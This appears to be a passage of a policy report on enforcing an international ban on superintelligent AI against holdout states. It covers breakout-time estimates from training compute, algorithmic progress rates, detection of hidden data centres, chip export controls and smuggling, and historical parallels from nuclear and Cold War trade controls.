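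Pressure on France would also affect the coalition's own supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025. Because the European Union sets trade policy for all its members, a tariff dispute with France would also be one with the Netherlands.

### North Korea

North Korea has broken more arms-control commitments than any other state in the table, and it voted with Russia against the resolution on autonomous weapons. Kim Jong Un has called AI for military drones a top priority, but the country has few resources for building AI. South Korean estimates put its electricity output at about 25 terawatt-hours a year, an average of less than three gigawatts, which is less than the Abu Dhabi campus alone would use.

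North Korea's strength is theft. American investigators blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Microsoft found that North Korean and Chinese groups were using an AI tool called ARTEX to break into cloud systems, according to seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026). North Korea could therefore hope to steal a model, or rent computing power under a false name, long before it could build a large cluster.

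### Why the defiant are often the weakest

North Korea would be the most likely of the six to refuse and is the least able to build superintelligence. Russia is probably the next most likely to refuse, and it is short of chips. The Gulf states will have far more chips but depend on the core for security and trade. More generally, the MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that most countries with many advanced chips rely heavily on the United States, China or both.

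This is partly a result of American policy. The United States has denied chips to its adversaries and approved sales to governments it trusts, so the states with the most reason to defy it have also found chips hardest to buy. This pattern will last only while the trusted governments stay friendly. In 1967 the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor, and twelve years later a revolution brought a hostile government to power.

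France is the main exception today, because it combines a capable laboratory with spare electricity, nuclear weapons and a history of refusing treaties that the superpowers wrote. India could become another within a few years if its planned data centres are finished and it still sees the ban as discriminatory. Russia would be a third if China supplied it with chips. The UAE is a less obvious case. Its government could seize clusters that American companies help to run, but it would then lose the companies' engineers and spare parts. Four of the six states have nuclear weapons, which would make them harder to coerce.

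### Choosing the wrong tool

The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue dangerous technology. Both are adversaries of the United States, and methods designed for them could do harm elsewhere. If the coalition threatened France or India when either mainly wanted a seat on the council, it would strengthen the politicians there who already called the ban a superpower cartel and give their national laboratories a security argument for more money.

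The United States restricted nuclear trade with India after its first nuclear test in 1974 and imposed wider sanctions after further tests in 1998, but India did not give way. Between 2005 and 2008, Washington tried recognition instead and opened civil nuclear trade. In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under international inspection and to continue its pause in testing. Critics said the deal rewarded a holdout, and India did keep its bombs. A coalition against ASI could not accept an equivalent compromise, so it would have to offer recognition in exchange for full compliance.

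Recognition also has a drawback, because every new seat on the council would add a veto. The coalition might keep the council small and instead give states like India a share in inspections or in the technical body that sets limits.

Generous offers can also be the wrong approach. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in exchange for a freeze on its plutonium programme. North Korea froze that programme but secretly began to pursue uranium enrichment. Historians still disagree about whether it always meant to cheat or lost faith in the deal when the reactors fell years behind schedule.

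Secrecy is especially easy to misread. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials took Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors as proof that he was hiding banned weapons. American investigators later concluded that he had destroyed his stocks years earlier and had stayed ambiguous about whether he still had them, partly to deter Iran. A government might conceal a data centre from a hostile neighbour for similar reasons.

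A coalition could reduce mistakes about a holdout's motive by making separate offers and watching which one changed the government's position. It could share test results with a sceptical state, offer a council seat to a resentful one and pay for inspectors where money was short. It could also ask for inspections without membership, as Taiwan accepts for its nuclear plants. A state that objected only to the council's make-up could agree to that, whereas a state with a secret project would have to stop it or risk discovery. If a government got what it asked for but then raised a new objection while its chip purchases kept rising, the coalition would have reason to think it had misjudged the motive.

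## Estimating how fast a holdout could move and whether it would be seen

A coalition that saw a holdout buying more chips would need to estimate how soon the holdout could use them to build a forbidden system. Arms-control specialists call this breakout time, measured from when the state decides to try. The coalition can stop a project only if breakout time is longer than the time it takes to notice the project, agree on a response and carry it out.

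Negotiators used the idea in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. They limited Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. They could calculate this because physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb requires; the IAEA's working figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Nobody knows how much computing ASI would require, so a coalition could calculate only how soon a holdout might finish a training run of a given size.

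### The breakout calculation

The time a run takes depends on four numbers:

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of time in use)

An H100 performs about 2×10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. This low-precision format is twice as fast as the 16-bit format used to define an H100-equivalent. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If they do useful work half the time, each contributes about 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen chips would then need about 63 million seconds, or two years, for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored clusters is based on this two-year estimate. Ten thousand chips would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in ten million seconds, or just under four months.

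| H100 chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

These times are optimistic for the developer. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. A run of 3×10^24 FLOP on that cluster should take about 17 days by the formula, but DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. A less skilled team would probably take longer.

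A run of 10^26 FLOP is a useful reference point because it is close to the present frontier. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the company's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). By the same calculation, Mistral's new cluster near Paris could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about five weeks, and the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi, once full of chips, could complete one in about six days.

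Anthropic's figure surprised people who had assumed that frontier models needed much more. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" is consistent with the largest models having used more, perhaps 3×10^26, and that the effect on an agreement depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. At 3×10^26, the run on ten thousand chips would take nearly a year instead of four months. That would give the coalition more time, but a year is still a short time to organise a response.

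Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers start at training runs of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a holdout that did not know its methods would need more than 10^26 FLOP to match the same models.

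### What the calculation leaves out

The formula covers one successful run, but developers also use a great deal of computing to test designs at small scale, most of which they discard, and sometimes to restart a large run that has gone wrong. DeepSeek said that its published training cost for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models, rather than to the final training of the models it released. A holdout working from published methods could skip some of this, but it would still have to get its own cluster and software to work.

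It would also need training data and people who know how to prepare it. Much of this knowledge concerns post-training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capabilities index. The gains came from later stages, so a developer with plenty of chips but little post-training experience might finish its run on time and still have a much weaker model.

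A holdout that already has a capable model, for instance one it has downloaded, could break out faster because it could skip pre-training and begin with post-training. The MIRI draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, less than it allows for pre-training. A hundred chips would reach that limit in twelve days.

A state without chips would first have to get them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing models, even though this shortens the breakout time.

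The largest omission is how far today's models are from ASI. A holdout that finished a 10^26 run might only have the equivalent of a system that thousands of companies already use, which would be no emergency. To reach ASI, it might need a hundred times more computing, or an idea that nobody has had. The coalition can therefore estimate with some confidence when a holdout could match a known model, but it can only guess when one could build ASI.

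### How better algorithms shorten the time

If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a constant factor each year, the number of years for it to fall a hundredfold is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of that factor. The computing needed to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall to 10^24 in 4.2 years at the threefold annual rate assumed in the MIRI draft, or in 2.6 years at a sixfold rate. For a model that takes 3×10^25 FLOP today, the fall to 10^24 would take 3.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.9 at the sixfold rate.

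Most estimates of how much algorithmic progress reduces the computing required fall between twofold and sixfold a year, the range the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the computing required halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year, another group estimated threefold, and Dario Amodei guessed fourfold.

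The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. This let the researchers compare models that had not been scored on the same tests. They acknowledge that treating capability as one number is a simplification. When they compared models more directly, their estimates ranged from twofold to four-hundredfold a year, with a median of about tenfold. They consider those estimates unreliable, and a coalition would be unwise to rely on any single rate for its security.

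The MIRI team's suggested rate of sixtyfold a year for developers who are catching up may be more relevant to a holdout, which would mostly repeat what others had done.

An average can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2. That one invention was worth nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A sudden jump might not give the coalition time to see its limits becoming unsafe, as steady progress would.

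Many of these algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, as Tom Davidson of Forethought explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In his example, which uses invented numbers, a technique cuts the computing needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A holdout confined to small clusters would then gain less from new algorithms than the average rates imply. This gives a coalition some reassurance about a cluster of sixteen chips, but less about a run of 10^24 FLOP, which no developer could carry out before about 2022.

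### If only holdouts did the research

All these rates describe a world in which thousands of people at well-equipped companies try to improve AI. The parties to the ban would stop most of that work, so progress would depend on whoever remained outside the ban.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Ryan Greenblatt's simple model of how research produces progress. In this model, the rate of progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the compute available for experiments raised to the power 0.45. Progress requires both, because researchers come up with the ideas and need chips to find out which ones work.

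Suppose that holdouts kept a tenth of the world's AI researchers and a tenth of its computing for experiments. The exponents add up to one, so progress would run at a tenth of its former speed. If the holdouts somehow kept all the researchers but only a tenth of the computing, progress would still fall to about 35% of its former speed.

AI systems that do research could reverse much of this slowdown by adding labour. The table shows how long it would take, under different assumptions, for the computing needed to match a 10^26 run to fall to 10^24. The shares and multipliers are invented, and the last two rows assume that AI adds labour without using the computing meant for experiments.

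| Who does the research | If the former rate was threefold | If it was sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as before the ban | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Holdouts with a tenth of the researchers and computing | 42 years | 26 years |
| The same holdouts, with AI multiplying their labour by 10 | 12 years | 7 years |
| The same holdouts, with AI multiplying their labour by 100 | 3.3 years | 2 years |

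The second row may be too optimistic even without AI doing the research. Rival companies keep secrets and often solve the same problem separately, so losing nine-tenths of them might slow progress by less than nine-tenths. The last row may be too pessimistic, because AIs that do research also need chips. A holdout with few chips would have to choose between running more of these AIs and testing their ideas.

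Some evidence of how far this has already gone comes from Anthropic. The evaluation group METR examined the company's research with unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI. He puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments, which also speeds up research. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

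If Tadepalli is right, denying a holdout chips would also slow its AI researchers. But if AI labour can largely replace experiments, a small cluster running a good existing model could make progress that the coalition had counted on preventing. In 2025, Scher and colleagues concentrated on controlling training because, they wrote, existing systems did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. They added that once AI could automate much of its own development, governments would have to control the running of models too. By late 2026, AI was much closer to that point, if it had not already reached it.

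### Finding a hidden cluster

Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to find and that one with 10,000 is probably also fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Large clusters are easier to detect than small ones largely because they use more electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment can nearly double that. A hundred thousand of them therefore need more than 100 megawatts, which requires transmission lines and a substation visible on commercial satellite images. Satellites can also detect the waste heat. A holdout could bury the lines, but satellites would probably record the digging. It could also put the chips inside an aluminium smelter, which already uses that much power, so the MIRI draft suggests sending inspectors to smelters. A thousand chips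 need only about a megawatt, as much as many factories and hospitals use.

Purchases and staff can also reveal a project. Its chips, servers, networking equipment and cooling systems have to come from a small number of suppliers. DeepSeek listed 199 authors for V3, so even an economical project involves about 200 specialists, plus the builders and technicians who work on the site, and any of them could become an informant.

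A state that expected to be watched could spread its chips across many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe 100,000 chips divided among twenty sites of 5,000, which train one model together over long-distance links. They expect such training to become practical, and note that a government determined to cheat could afford it even if it cost 30% more. They also think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each site. If 10,000 chips were divided among twenty sites, each site would have 500 chips and use less than a megawatt.

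For this reason they recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas a suitable building could be almost anywhere. But tracking has had large gaps so far. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 could fill several clusters large enough for a 10^26 run, and the width of the range shows how little outsiders know about where the chips are.

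Better algorithms make a hidden project harder to find each year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a job that takes ten thousand chips four months today would take a thousand chips the same time in about two years, and a hundred chips in about four. The project would shrink from a size that intelligence agencies can probably find to one they probably cannot. If progress slowed to a tenth of that speed, the same change would take about four decades. Over the long run, restricting research on algorithms would do more to keep a holdout's project detectable than adding satellites.

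### What outsiders lose without consent

The MIRI team's estimates of what can be found assume that the government has joined the ban and is helping with the search. Its officials would register every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. These deadlines closely match the time each size of cluster would need to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP. A thousand chips would need 12 days, and a hundred would need 117.

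A holdout would have no such schedule, and its government might itself be hiding the chips. The table shows how the MIRI team rated each method for checks between parties, and the likely effect of a refusal.

| Method | Cluster sizes for which it is very useful | If the state refuses inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting by owners | 16 chips and above | Lost |
| Visits by inspectors | 100 chips and above | Lost |
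| Sales records | 16 chips and above | Only for sellers in party states |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 chips and above | Satellites only |
| Electricity monitoring | 10,000 chips and above | Visible power lines and heat, but no meter readings |
| Watching the black market | 16 to 10,000 chips | Only outside the country |
| Whistleblowers | 16 chips and above | Possible, at much greater personal risk |

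In a holdout state, the detection methods that still work best are those for large sites. To find sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips, the coalition would depend on sales records, smugglers' contacts and informants, and would have no inspectors to check this information. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification requires some participation from the monitored country.

Efforts to detect secret nuclear plants in such conditions have both succeeded and failed. American, British and French intelligence agencies found the enrichment plant that Iran was building inside a mountain near Qom, and their governments exposed it in September 2009, about two years before it began enriching uranium. North Korea expelled inspectors in April 2009. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges, at a complex that satellites had photographed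 for decades. Centrifuge plants use little electricity, so they are a better parallel for small clusters than for large data centres.

Training a model and running one can look much the same from orbit, so even a data centre that everyone can see is a problem if nobody can go inside. In states that have joined the ban, inspectors could connect the chips with cables that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one. They could also compare the operator's account of what the chips are doing with measurements of power use and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart think these measurements would work best if inspectors also had temporary access to the code. All of this requires entry to the building. A holdout with a large commercial data centre could therefore switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model without any new construction, and other states would not get the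 warning that a secret site gives during the years it takes to build.

False alarms are just as possible, because cryptocurrency mines are also warehouses with heavy power lines and large fans. A coalition that treated every suspicious substation as an ASI project would soon lose the trust of the states whose informants and sales records it needed.

Monitors might not learn that they had missed something until a holdout released a model better than its known chips could explain. The holdout would have hidden computing or better algorithms, and in either case it could break out sooner than estimated. Chips missing from sales records would be an earlier sign, and a halt in published research can be another. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin that the Americans were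 probably building a bomb.

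## Cutting off new chips and chipmaking machines

Chips are the part of a banned superintelligence project that a state is least able to make for itself. If a coalition could keep new chips from reaching a holdout, the holdout's breakout time would depend on the chips it already had. The United States has tried something similar against China since October 2022, with mixed results.

### Who controls each step

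An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of fast memory. A company such as Nvidia designs the processor with specialised software. TSMC then makes it, using ASML's lithography machines to project the pattern onto silicon layer by layer. Other companies supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory on a common base.

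The times in the table are rough judgments for an outsider with China's money and industry, since nearly all the evidence comes from China.

| Step | Who controls it | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Mainly Nvidia | Two to three years |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Several years, or none if old copies are good enough |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | ASML | About ten years |
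| Fabrication | TSMC | Four to five years with foreign machines, ten or more without |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two years for first supplies, more than four for large volumes |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Two to three years |

Designing AI chips is among the easier steps. Google took about fifteen months to design its first AI chip and put it to work in 2015, and Huawei has sold its own AI chips since 2019. Nvidia's lead rests partly on its programming tools, which most AI developers already use. The software for Chinese chips is bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. It is harder to judge how well Chinese designers would manage with domestic substitutes for American design software, because the United States cut off access for only a few months at most in 2025.

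EUV lithography is by far the hardest step. ASML's machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and collect the extreme ultraviolet light the tin gives off. Brighter light means more chips per hour. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt light source that it says has 90% Chinese components (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production machines reach around 500 watts. The start-up promised a commercial product in three to five years, but experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

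The light source is also only one component. The mirrors in ASML's machines come from a single German supplier, Zeiss. ASML shipped its first research machines in 2006, but phones containing chips made with EUV did not reach shops until 2019. Chinese engineers have built a prototype of a whole machine, but it had made no chips by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

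China is further along with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It has begun producing its own advanced version, as Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. James puts Chinese output at about five lithography machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. A factory can print fine patterns with DUV light by exposing each layer several times, which takes longer and causes more defects. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used this method, on imported machines, to make chips roughly as advanced as TSMC's were in 2018.

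A factory needs more than machines to be productive. TSMC already knew the process and could buy every tool it wanted, but its first advanced plant in Arizona, announced in May 2020, did not begin volume production until the end of 2024.

Memory is currently China's tightest bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Chinese production to grow too slowly for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic and forecasts that China will be independent in AI processors by 2027 or 2028 and in advanced memory by 2028. It cites the fast growth of Huawei's chip sales, but Huawei can also increase sales by using stockpiled foreign parts. Packaging is less of an obstacle because Chinese firms already package Huawei's chips.

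Other likely holdouts are much further behind. Russia presented its first domestic lithography machine in 2024. It prints features of about 350 nanometres, a level the industry reached in the mid-1990s.

### What Article VI would require

Article VI of the MIRI draft would have inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Notes on the article on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website suggest monitoring the plants that make HBM and processors first, then packaging, testing and server assembly. Some of the same factories also make phone chips, but inspectors could easily tell the two apart because AI chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices and far more HBM.

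Inspectors could also compare totals, as the IAEA does when it checks uranium. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much advanced processor, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. Inspectors with access to factory records could make much more precise estimates. If a packaging plant received memory for 100,000 chips and shipped 95,000, its managers would have to account for the rest.

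Under the draft, members would normally get approval to buy chips from one another, but moving chipmaking machines would require consensus. Non-parties would normally be refused both. According to the notes, the rule for machines is stricter because their effect lasts longer. An AI chip typically stays in use for only a few years, while a factory can make new ones for many. The drafters particularly fear that a state might join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

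This rule would affect China most. If China joined the ban, it would gain access to Nvidia's best chips, but the United States could still block every EUV machine. China could reasonably complain that the ban made its dependence on foreign technology permanent. The United States would answer that if China had its own EUV machines, it would lose little by leaving the ban.

The executive council could also cap the number of chips produced, which would limit what a smuggler could steal and what a departing member could take with it. The notes suggest banning the production of new AI chips if monitoring failed altogether. That would cut off smugglers' supply of new chips, but everyone else would lose the medical, commercial and other permitted uses of those chips. Inspectors would still have to visit factories to check that they made only other kinds of chip.

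### What American controls slowed and what China built anyway

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, first required licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded with chips that fell just under the limits. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits a year later. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 24 more types of manufacturing equipment, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study that compares the controls with those of the Cold War.

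China still makes far less computing power than it wants. Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

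The controls probably caused a good part of this gap, because they apply directly to the machines and memory that Chinese firms lack. But they also gave Huawei customers. The company expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, as Chinese firms look for alternatives to Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

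Some of Huawei's progress relied on silicon made by TSMC, which investigators found in 2024 when they took apart one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC had apparently made the silicon for another customer, which passed it on to Huawei. A coalition would therefore have to check who receives unfinished parts as well as finished chips.

A policy can keep a rival behind and still leave it with far more chips than a ban could tolerate in a holdout. China's output of AI chips is small, and American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 in 2025. Even so, that many chips would have had more than ten times the computing power of the ten thousand H100s that could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in four months.

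### The rules in late 2026

American policy now both loosens and tightens the controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's H200, a faster relative of the H100, from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that this could allow up to a million chips. The head of the bureau reportedly pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet only about 40,000 had arrived by November, by the estimate of Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

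The Bureau of Industry and Security has been stricter about other countries. In May it reminded exporters that foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China need licences too (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). On 16 November the bureau began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers unusually likely to pass the chips on. Sellers must investigate who owns their customers, and companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get licences, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The same rule tightened controls on rented computing.

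### How many chips smugglers moved

The best public estimate of chip smuggling into China, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. It added up the missing chips alleged in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each seemed to sell. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, which are close for an illegal trade. But the methods are not fully independent, because some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence. The result also depends heavily on how much smuggling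 goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but thought anything from 10% to 80% was possible.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, shows why the figures are so uncertain. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald reports that Nvidia's auditors found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all the rest in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia took this long to count one customer's chips, outside inspectors would need the right to enter warehouses and check serial numbers themselves.

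### What changes with China inside

If China joined the ban, the present controls would lose their main target. Most smuggling serves Chinese buyers, who would have little reason to pay smugglers once they could buy chips legally. The remaining targets, such as Russia or North Korea, have smaller budgets and fewer companies through which to hide purchases.

A holdout would need far fewer chips than smugglers probably moved into China. One hundredth as many would be 6,600 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six months. A leak of that size could defeat a ban, though it hardly weakened the American controls, which aimed to preserve a lead.

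If China joined the ban, inspectors would also enter Huawei's and SMIC's factories. These companies would otherwise be a holdout's most likely suppliers as soon as they could make more than China needed. China's membership would make them another chokepoint, but only if Beijing enforced the rules on its own exporters.

The nuclear record gives some reason for doubt. A few years after China joined the NPT, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium centrifuges. Beijing said its leaders had not known of the sale, and in 1996 it promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors. Whether or not China's leaders knew, a similar sale could supply a holdout. Beijing would have similar worries about American exports to friends such as India. Each superpower would need inspectors in the other's factories, since neither could rely on export papers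 alone.

### The quarrels inside CoCom

The Western allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc for much longer, from 1949 to 1994. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It worked by informal agreement rather than a treaty, partly because some governments did not want to publicize their trade restrictions.

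*Hard Then, Harder Now* traces how this discipline weakened. Members could ask for exceptions, and by the 1970s there were thousands a year. The United States asked for many, including one for precision grinding machines that probably helped the Soviet Union make its missiles more accurate. In the 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling machines, which it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. French officials defended those sales partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well".

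American attempts to force allies to comply caused further quarrels. In 1982 Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Several allied governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, told their firms to honour their contracts, and Reagan withdrew the measures within months. The United States faces similar resentment today. Bills in the US Senate would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News.

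CoCom may still have delayed the Soviet military. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet purchases and theft had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes much of the remaining gap to the Soviet economy, which could obtain foreign technology but rarely copied it well or spread it to other factories.

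By that explanation, today's China is harder to restrict than the Soviet Union was, because Chinese companies do learn from the technology they obtain. If China joined the ban, the remaining holdout might be more like the Soviet Union, able to steal a machine but unable to build an industry around it. The ban could also restrict far fewer goods than CoCom, which eventually covered ordinary personal computers. But the shared fear that held CoCom together would be weaker in a coalition of the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands. If one supplier state began granting exceptions, its competitors would soon ask for their own, as Toshiba's case suggests.

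### Whether chips will remain a chokepoint

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that governments are wrong to treat chips as a permanent chokepoint. Smuggling is widespread and profitable. Better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released highly competitive models despite the controls. The think tank adds that countries now compete over how widely they use AI as well as over who builds the best model.

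DeepSeek is a weaker example than it first appears. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that its parent company had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced available, by mid-2022, before the controls began. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek's later reliance on Huawei's chips delayed the training of its next model, and that the company still ran most of its services on Western hardware. Contrary to Chatham House, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

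McGuire and Chatham House disagree largely because they apply different standards. McGuire considers whether China can match Nvidia, which the evidence indicates it can't do soon, while Chatham House considers whether a country can build advanced AI without matching Nvidia. DeepSeek shows that a well-prepared country can. That possibility matters for a ban, but a ban would also restrict research on algorithms that make small clusters more useful, which the American controls do not attempt to do. The wide use of existing AI hardly matters for a ban that permits it.

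Chatham House proposes combining several controls, including limits on the computing power used for training and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. The MIRI draft already combines chip controls with training limits. Evidence from lithography suggests that control over chipmaking could hold for about ten years against a capable outsider, and longer against most others. A coalition could use that time to persuade holdouts, but MIRI thinks a halt might have to last several decades, and the coalition could not count on the same chokepoints for that long.

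### China's leverage through rare earths

China has its own chokepoint because it refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and for many lasers and motors, including some in chipmaking machines. In 2025 it cut off supplies of rare-earth minerals and magnets to the United States. SemiAnalysis reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said Washington had to let Nvidia resume some sales to China to restart those shipments. By August 2025 the Trump administration had allowed exports of both Nvidia's H20 chip and the design software it had restricted that spring.

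This is the most worrying episode in the record for a ban, because a government traded away a security control within months to solve a supply problem. If China stayed outside a ban or left it, it could demand the same trade again. It could also offer minerals to individual members that agreed to sell it chips.

As a founding member, China could use this leverage for the coalition by denying magnets to a holdout's factories. It could also still use it against its partners in a dispute, just as the United States could use its control over chip design. The threat should weaken over time. After China restricted rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan in 2010, Japan reduced its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade. Members that wanted to resist such pressure would have to start building mines and refineries well before a dispute.

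### Signs of leakage

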